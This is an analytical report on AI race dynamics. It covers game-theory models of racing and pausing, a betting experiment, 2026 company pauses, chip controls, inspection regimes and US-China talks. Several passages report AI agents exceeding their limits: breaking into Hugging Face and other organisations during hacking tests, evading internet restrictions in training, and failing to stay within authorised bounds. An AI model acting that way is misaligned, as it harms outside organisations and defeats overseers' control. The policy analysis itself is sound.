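In these models each side chooses its safety level once, but real AI companies can watch their competitors and change course, so information matters in a different way. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster can happen only while the best AI is ahead of safety research, and it permanently ends both firms' profits.

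Fudenberg and Koh find that if the risk is low, both firms race, and if it is high, they can slow to a safe pace without any government intervention. In between, both racing and pacing are stable, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone. A necessary condition for their pacing strategy is

Effective risk ≥ (1 − speed of safety research) × growth in profits when both race

If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and joint racing raises profits by 20 per cent a year, purely selfish firms would tolerate any effective risk below 10 per cent a year, which is a great deal of danger. They would be more careful if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

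Hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model where the danger comes only from developing new technology. In that model, competitors advance too far even when they observe each other perfectly, and further when their information is delayed. Public information is dangerous in the one-shot models because a team can use it to see when a gamble could win, but it helps in Fudenberg and Koh's contest because a firm can pause for as long as its rival does and resume if the rival cheats.

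### When would a pause serve a state's own interest?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence. It responds to critics such as James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, who argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

Each of two states either races or pauses. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if that state wins, while pausing carries none but costs speed. The result depends on four variables:

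- the gap in capability between the leader and the follower
- the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the loser gets nothing
- technological uncertainty, which makes the outcome depend more on luck
- the cost of losing control of the AI, measured against a safe victory worth 1

Roussel and colleagues find four possible cases. Both states race if they fear defeat more than catastrophe. Both pause if catastrophe would be severe enough. In a third case, the outcome depends on trust, because each prefers to pause if the other does but to race if the other races. In the fourth, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the follower races to catch up.

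To test the claim that a moratorium can serve a state's interest, take two equally capable states, a winner's advantage of 1 and uncertainty of 0.1, and vary only the cost of losing control. At a cost of 1, catastrophe is as far below defeat as victory is above it. Their equations give one state these payoffs:

| Cost of losing control | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Result |
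|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Trust decides |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

At a cost of 1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both paused. At a cost of 4, neither state gains by breaking a joint pause, but neither wants to pause alone. At a cost of 10, each would pause even if the other raced. These incentives change at costs of about 1.6 and 8.9.

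The conclusion therefore holds at a fairly modest cost for a joint moratorium, but only at a much higher one for a unilateral moratorium. Pethokoukis's objection is right for equal states as long as the cost is below 8.9. Both thresholds move when the other assumptions change:

| Assumption changed | Joint pause becomes stable at a cost of | Each pauses regardless at a cost of |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 8.9 |
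| Uncertainty of 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7 instead of 1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Risk of 5% when racing | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Risk of 30% when racing | 0.6 | 21.3 |

Higher risk makes it easier for states to keep a joint pause but harder for one state to pause alone. Pausing alone is harder because, in this model, a state that takes more risk also moves faster, so a paused rival would almost certainly lose. If racing added danger without adding as much speed, the case for pausing alone would be stronger.

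A capability gap also changes the result. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 88 per cent of the time when both states act alike. With this gap, both states race at costs up to about 1.4, only the follower races between 1.4 and 3.6, and above 3.6 both pause without needing to trust each other. A clear lead therefore makes a moratorium easier at high costs, but at a cost of 2.5 it prevents the joint pause that two equal states could have kept.

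The 15 per cent figure is uncertain. Roussel and colleagues derive it from surveys in which, for example, 38 to 51 per cent of more than 2,700 AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes. The surveys did not measure how much of that danger comes from racing or how much a pause would remove.

The model also overstates the value of a joint pause, because it assumes that one of the two states still wins and gets the full benefit of safe superintelligence. A real moratorium would delay that benefit, possibly for decades. If a joint pause were worth 0.25 to each state instead of 0.5, a state would break it at any cost below 3.6, rather than below 1.6.

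Governments act on the harm they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived harm is rising, and point to open letters, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. Some of their evidence is out of date, since President Trump revoked the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI safety in January 2025. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete experience of it. Two of the seven people who wrote the moratorium paper are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Readers can easily check the equations, but these affiliations may have influenced the claim about perceptions.

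### An experiment with 338 people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment in which pairs of participants, acting as companies, raced each other for money. In each round they chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted nine rounds on average, and the player who had gone furthest won a 100-point prize.

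Players who won or tied could lose everything. This risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. If both players always chose Safe over nine rounds, each would earn about 59 points. If both always chose Unsafe, each would expect about 61 points in the 10 per cent group, 27 in the 60 per cent group and 7 in the 90 per cent group. Many participants still chose Unsafe often in all three groups.

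Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for either of their two preregistered hypotheses. Participants behaved no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The clearest pattern in the exploratory analysis that followed was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the full models, the odds rose by 80 to 90 per cent for players who had just chosen Safe themselves and were level with their opponent.

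The effect of falling behind, which gives the study its title, is weaker. After rounds in which both players chose Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It also seems to disappear among players who had just chosen Unsafe.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people take more risks with a competitor than without one. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. The results suggest that people copy an opponent's recklessness. If AI developers behave similarly, they could copy a rival's decision to cut corners, or its decision to be careful if they can see it.

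### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. It had previously promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

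This condition closely resembles Armstrong and colleagues' result that a team can be more cautious when it is further ahead. The policy is good evidence that competition influences how much caution Anthropic is willing to promise, but it does not show that the company has since taken a risk it would otherwise have avoided. "A competitor" could also mean OpenAI or Google, so the policy is only weak evidence about the effect of competition with China in particular.

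Later that year both companies stopped some work. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the website Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning until 28 August.

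After its models broke into three real organisations during faulty tests, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Competitors kept releasing models. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, for example, released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, according to 9to5Mac's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026).

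In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

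These pauses show that a company can stop while its rivals continue, but they are weaker evidence that a company would give up its position for safety. A two-week pause is short compared with the four to eight months by which Chinese models trailed American ones, although it matters more between American competitors. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the delayed run. Shelving a finished model that customers were waiting for was probably a larger sacrifice.

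The companies also stopped after something had gone wrong, whereas the promise Anthropic dropped was to stop before anything did. The models of Armstrong and Roussel do not include accidents that serve as warnings, since their disasters are sudden and final. In practice, a company whose agents attack another business faces investigators, angry customers and possibly new laws. Competition may therefore leave room for repairs after an accident while still discouraging caution beforehand. The accidents might not have happened if the companies had been in less of a hurry, but the public record is not enough to tell.

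On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk soon supported the idea. If the risk is in the range where both racing and pacing are stable, such statements could help companies settle on pacing. But a company can easily call for slowing down without doing so, and outsiders can't easily see its internal progress. Critics also warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies' profits.

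### Does giving up regulation buy security?

A government may accept that racing is dangerous and still think losing would be worse. Safety rules then look like a luxury to give up for national security. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". One of his examples is a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in the United States. Supporters of the ban warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban in May 2025, but it did not become law.

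Abiri argues that giving up rules to develop AI faster makes sense only if faster development gives a lasting lead, rules slow developers down considerably, and the lead makes the country safer than the rules would. He rejects all three assumptions.

On the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. This overstates how quickly a lead disappears, because scores converge when a test becomes too easy. The best Chinese models were still months behind in 2026. The United States owes much of its lead to chips, an advantage it would keep under stricter safety rules.

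Abiri's second argument is that good regulation often helps innovation. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental rules, and one review concluded that these generally had little effect on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. This is better evidence that rules do companies little harm than that they make companies faster. By analogy, AI safety rules might produce safer models without producing more capable ones. Since 2023, China has required many public AI services to pass a security assessment, mainly to control political content. Its developers have still stayed close to the frontier, which is some evidence that companies can remain competitive under such rules.

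Abiri's security worries are cyberattacks and mass disinformation in the near term, later AI that helps small groups make biological weapons, and finally systems that nobody can control. He argues that in each case, a country that removes its safeguards exposes itself to the danger it hoped to avoid by winning.

The best reply is that American rules do not bind foreign developers. If a Chinese company publishes a model that can help design a pathogen, American restrictions on OpenAI will not remove the danger. The United States may also need the best AI for its defence. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a larger lead can also take more precautions without being overtaken, so a country could deregulate now, build up a lead, and use it to make its AI safer later.

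That plan works only if the rival does not do the same and the leader uses its lead for safety. If both countries drop their rules and speed up equally, the gap between them stays the same and both are less safe. The argument about foreign models is stronger, but it justifies investing in defences more than it justifies abolishing domestic safeguards, because a pathogen designed with an American model would be just as deadly.

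Rules also differ greatly in how much they slow developers. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, one of the safeguards Abiri wants to keep, is mostly done by the companies that sell DNA and does not delay training a frontier model. A government can also approve power lines and data centres faster without dropping any safety tests. The hard choices are about rules that delay the models themselves, such as requiring developers to complete long safety tests before release.

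## If the leader slows down, how soon does a rival catch up?

If long safety tests held back American models for six months, Chinese developers might gain less than six months on them. Chinese developers learn much from American ones, and would have less and less to learn if the Americans stopped advancing. How long the leader can wait without losing its lead depends on how much of its rival's progress is the rival's own work.

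*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a leading country and a follower in this position. The model's numbers are assumptions for a scenario, and its results are only as reliable as those assumptions.

### Twelve months to close a six-month gap

The model measures capability on an index. An AI at 0 can automate the engineering work in AI research, and an AI at 1 surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months. When it reaches 0, the follower is six months behind, at −0.0585. From then on:

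Follower's monthly progress = own research + diffusion rate × gap

Own research = 0.0016 × 2^(t/12) × 10^F

Here t is the number of months since the start, and F is the follower's position on the index. The factor 2^(t/12) reflects how the follower's research capacity doubles every year as it adds compute. The factor 10^F reflects how research speeds up as AI models become more useful for it.

Diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month. The gap starts at 0.0585, so diffusion initially adds 0.0585 × 0.106 = 0.0062 a month, while the follower's own research adds 0.0014. Diffusion therefore supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress.

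If the leader halts, the follower draws level after 12 months. At its starting speed it would take less than eight, but each month it copies about a tenth of the remaining gap, so it copies less as the gap shrinks. After six months the gap is about 0.023. Diffusion then adds only 0.0024 a month, slightly more than the follower's own research, which has grown to 0.0022. The follower's own research closes most of the remaining gap.

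A follower six months behind the leader, with as much compute, would catch up in 4.4 months even if it copied nothing. It would take less than six months because research capacity has grown since the leader made the same progress.

### Where the twelve months come from

The 12-month catch-up time is an input to the model. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, had proposed a lag of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12. Gan chose the diffusion rate and the speed of the follower's research to fit a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up. The 81 per cent is the share diffusion would need to have if both figures were right, not a measurement. In a simpler version of the model with constant speeds, a four-month lag would imply a share of 94 per cent, and an eight-month lag 58 per cent.

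The lag is the only one of these inputs with independent support, since most testers in 2026 put Chinese models four to eight months behind. The large role of diffusion is harder to reconcile with the finding of Mertens and colleagues that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. The two percentages measure different things, because theirs comes from comparing finished models and Gan's describes a follower's monthly progress. But Gan's equation assumes that diffusion requires no chips. If new techniques improve performance mainly when used at large scale, a follower that is short of chips will close less than a tenth of the gap each month.

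Weaker diffusion can help or hurt the leader, depending on whether something else replaces it:

| Follower, six months behind | Share of diffusion at the start | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 81% | 12.0 |
| Less diffusion, more own research | 41% | 7.6 |
| No diffusion, own research keeps pace | 0% | 6.0 |
| No diffusion, as much compute as the leader | 0% | 4.4 |
| Diffusion rate halved, own research unchanged | 69% | 14.9 |

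A follower that stays six months behind a moving leader must advance as fast as the leader, whether by copying or through its own research. If it copies less than the main case assumes, its own research must be stronger, and a halt by the leader would hardly slow it down. The last row describes a follower that copies less without stronger research of its own, so it would already be falling further behind before the halt. The delayed Chinese releases of late 2026 look more like this case, though they cover only a few months.

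The main case also assumes that the follower's own research is very weak, worth only what 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would produce. By Colin Kahl's figures, Chinese companies control about a seventh as much AI compute as American ones. In Gan's equations, a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute would need about ten months to catch up without diffusion. Diffusion at the assumed rate would cut that to about seven, but the follower's lag would then have been shrinking before the leader halted. National totals are a crude guide to what any one developer can use. Even so, 12 months looks optimistic for the United States, and seven to ten would be a safer assumption.

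### When slowing down alone backfires

The leader doesn't have to stop completely. In the model, it stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower could through its own research, because a follower cannot overtake by copying. In the main case, this takes less than 1 per cent of the leader's compute, but staying ahead does not guarantee safety.

Each country's AI programme carries a monthly chance of catastrophe, which rises with the capability of its systems and the speed at which they improve. Safety research lowers it. A year of such research cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two thirds, but the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. The AI Futures Project's worked example puts the risk from a leader at full speed at 75 per cent. That is a judgement and a very pessimistic one, so the differences between policies matter more than the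 levels:

| Policy | Chance of a catastrophe anywhere |
|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% |
| Leader limits its monthly risk | 97% |
| Leader does its research with older models | 87% |
| Leader pauses for 12 months and continues safety research | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months and continue safety research | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months and continue safety research | 7% |

The limit on monthly risk reduces the danger from the leader's own systems from 75 to 65 per cent, but it slows the leader mainly near the end, when its systems are most dangerous. The less careful follower then reaches almost the same level, and the world spends longer with two dangerous programmes instead of one. An early pause, while the leader's systems are still fairly weak, avoids this. The leader uses the time for safety research and restarts with more compute, but it has to restart within 12 months to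 keep its lead.

The results in the table depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to reach 1 also ends the danger from the other, for example by intervening against its systems. If it cannot, the chance of catastrophe is 99 per cent when both race, 94 per cent after the leader pauses for 12 months, and 79 per cent after a joint pause of 24 months. Most of the benefit of pausing alone therefore comes from the winner's ability to neutralise its rival's AI. Arbel and Tokson doubt that any country would gain such power. If they are right, a pause by one side would do little to reduce the risk.

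### Why a joint pause becomes harder to keep

If both countries pause, neither gains on the other, but each could cheat. In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 from a pause that both respect, 3.2 from cheating undetected and 1.0 from an open race. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both race. A 32 per cent chance of being caught is enough to remove the temptation, because

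0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 = 2.5

Deterrence in this sense still leaves a cheat with a 68 per cent chance of success, which a cautious government might not accept.

During a pause, inspectors have to find a secret programme before it catches up with the leader, and the longer the pause lasts, the less time they have. Both countries keep accumulating chips, so a programme that starts later runs faster. A follower that started at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to catch the leader. Starting after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though the gap in capability is the same. Inspections must therefore become more intensive to keep the same chance of detecting a secret programme, and eventually their burden outweighs the benefit of the pause.

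In the example, the pause can last 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, it can last until month 31.8, when too little of a three-year pause remains for cheating to succeed before the planned restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, the two countries never agree to pause. If the honest side needs two months to restart its programme, the limit falls from 18.9 months to 10.9. If both sides commit to doing the same amount of safety research, the limit rises to 25.5 months, because a safer pause is worth more to both.

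A pause is harder for countries that are closer to each other in AI development. A follower six months behind with equal compute could catch up in 4.4 months, and the two countries could not pause at the original monitoring cost. They could start a pause if monitoring cost half as much.

The dates mean little because Gan made up the payoffs and gave the agreement game milder risks than the rest of the model. With the 80 per cent risk of a race from the table above, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather wait than restart, because racing would be too dangerous. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the pause can last only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

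The finding that the time to respond shrinks is more robust, since it follows from the growth in compute alone. It also suggests that governments could counter the problem by limiting the installation of new chips during the pause, as well as the training of new AI systems. The model doesn't include this option because it takes the growth of compute as given.

### Hidden models and inspections

A developer can use a powerful model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. Fudenberg and Koh calculated how large a lead a firm in their contest can build during this delay:

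Hidden lead = delay × (1 − speed of safety research)

If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed and both are meant to match its pace, a firm that secretly races for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. It keeps that lead even if its rival then races too. The delay before the rival notices matters at intermediate levels of risk, where pacing holds only if progress becomes visible soon enough.

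The delay their formula allows depends heavily on the risk of disaster. Suppose a firm's full-speed development raises its own profits by 50 per cent a year and cuts its rival's by 30, and firms discount future profits by 25 per cent a year. If racing carries an 11 per cent yearly risk of disaster, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if each sees the other's progress within about five months. At a risk of 15 per cent, they could tolerate a delay of more than two years. Firms that can tolerate only a short delay would therefore gain most from letting outsiders see their unreleased models, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that these outsiders could be evaluators who work inside the companies.

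In an agreement between states, the inspectors would need access to the other side's data centres. The AI Futures Project described such a system in July 2026 in *AI 2040: Plan A*. In this scenario the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and start again in 2040. Each declares its compute. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, developers train models only in audited clusters, and both sides open up their research. The five-year pause is more than three times as long as the limit in Gan's main example.

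Finding a secret programme could be difficult. Chips are easier to count than ideas, but nobody knows how many of them smugglers have moved to China. A secret programme also would not need a frontier-sized cluster. In the main case, the programme that catches a paused leader in 12 months has research worth less than a fiftieth of the leader's compute.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access needed to prove compliance can also reveal weaknesses to an enemy. Gan counts the money spent on monitoring but not this loss of security. Also, if the leader in AI opens its research to show that it is not cheating, the follower can learn from it faster, which leaves inspectors less time.

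### Restricting the rival

A government that wants more time can try to slow the follower with chip controls and protection against distillation and theft. In the model's main case, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to its catch-up time, and halving diffusion adds 2.9 months. Both are large interventions for small gains, and Gan did not estimate whether they are feasible or what they would cost.

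The ranking of the two measures also depends on the follower mostly copying. At constant speeds, if the catch-up time is twice the lag, a 10 per cent cut in its own research delays the follower as much as a 10 per cent cut in diffusion. If the catch-up time is closer to the lag, as it would be for a follower with strong research of its own, chip controls add more delay.

Chip restrictions should make an agreement easier to keep, because a longer catch-up time gives inspectors longer to detect cheating. They could also make an agreement harder to reach, because a government that cannot buy the chips it wants has reason to suspect that a proposal to slow down is another way to hold it back. Washington would benefit from knowing whether Beijing would accept limits while the restrictions continue or only in exchange for relaxing them, but no public offer has tested this.

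### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that states rely on fear of sabotage, instead of trust, to restrain one another. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state close to dominating others through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then attack power supplies or data centres. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

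To keep such a conflict limited, they wanted states to state clearly what they would attack and why, and to build large data centres away from cities. Alongside deterrence, they proposed keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and investing in domestic chip production.

This approach needs no treaty or permission to inspect, but it does need good intelligence, since a state has to learn of a dangerous project before it succeeds. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who criticised the proposal in 2025, doubted that states could agree on what should trigger an attack, detect that trigger in advance, or do enough damage. Satellites can detect a nuclear launch because it is a single event, whereas AI capability rises gradually, much of it inside companies. After an attack, a developer can also restore a copy of its model's weights in another data centre.

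Defenders can reply that deterrence does not require certainty. A government may hold back if it has a fair chance of losing a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars, much as a 32 per cent chance of being caught is enough in Gan's game. But the penalty in that game is a race, whereas sabotage could lead to war between nuclear powers. A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would also ruin the state that made it.

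After Iran damaged data centres in the Emirates in March 2026, officials there reportedly planned to disperse future ones rather than stop building them. Other states that feared sabotage would probably do the same, which would make both attacks and inspections harder. But the Emirates were not trying to build superintelligence and Iran was not trying to prevent it, so the case is better evidence about the vulnerability of data centres than about deterrence.

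### What developers proposed in 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). By September the letter had 1,386 signatures.

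The signatories argued that no company or country can slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They did not ask for a pause. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. It would not require either company to do anything until the tools for slowing down existed and governments chose to use them. But few executives had previously said in public that they might need a way to slow down. Around the same time, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that society might need time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

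Amodei went further in September, when he called for slower development in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he did so because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents might be able to do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

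He proposed that outside evaluators first work permanently inside each company, with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would too.

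Evaluators are the most useful part of this plan that a company can adopt alone, because they reduce the secrecy that makes cheating attractive in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But they would inform American companies only about each other, not about DeepSeek or Moonshot. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the democracies, and wants tighter controls on chips and chip-making machines, as well as stronger measures against model theft and distillation.

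Amodei's extra year or two is longer than the American lead. Even in the main case of Gan's model, a leader that halts has only 12 months before a rival catches up. Amodei wants to slow progress rather than halt it, which allows more time, but a two-year delay would still need either much stronger restrictions on China or China's participation.

Critics in the United States object to who is proposing the slowdown as well as to the plan itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous but objects to an industry that polices itself. He notes that Anthropic was leading the contest and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow the contest down. A slower pace could protect a company that is ahead, but it could also cost that company money, and Amodei asked for legislation in the same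 essay. The commercial motive therefore does not refute his argument, though it is a good reason for someone other than the companies to set the limits.

In November Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), with principles for AI legislation and a list of steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that these standards are still far too low, and that a company racing towards superintelligence to set a good example also encourages others to race. That month Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, went further than pacing and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, who found it "hard to imagine" that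 humans could control a vastly more capable superintelligence.

Neither government accepted the proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down. He also quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's essay as an attempt to restrain China's AI and preserve American dominance. That accusation was easy to make because Amodei had called for more export controls.

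### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they also agreed on a regular dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November. A channel lets one government warn the other that an AI system has gone out of control, or ask whether an attack was deliberate. It could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding without requiring either side to slow down or admit inspectors.

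The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Expectations were low. The American rule on renting chips abroad had appeared days earlier, and GZERO Media quoted the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd as saying that China wanted such meetings to be scripted and to produce "zero outcomes".

Afterwards the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The accounts are compatible, but Xinhua's describes a proposal by Xi rather than an agreement, and does not mention military decisions. VOA notes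 that no written statement from the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

The understanding resembles one that Xi reached with President Biden in Lima in November 2024, when both said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more decisions and is vaguer, because "involved" could mean that an officer chooses every target or that he approves a list he has no time to read. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations.

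The leaders settled even less on civilian AI. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards. Asked what these would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that Vladimir Putin, who joined them for a three-way meeting, spoke of a general agreement to watch some uses of AI for security threats. The three leaders' joint declaration covered strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations.

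Nothing made public from Shenzhen limits the training of frontier models, the growth of compute or the use of AI to build better AI. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he added that the technology needed watching. Bessent said that Washington would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Miller writes in *The chip war's next battleground* that the meeting also ended without extending the trade truce of October 2025, which expires in January. Diplomats who want to discuss data-centre inspections may therefore have to do so during a new dispute over chips and rare earths.
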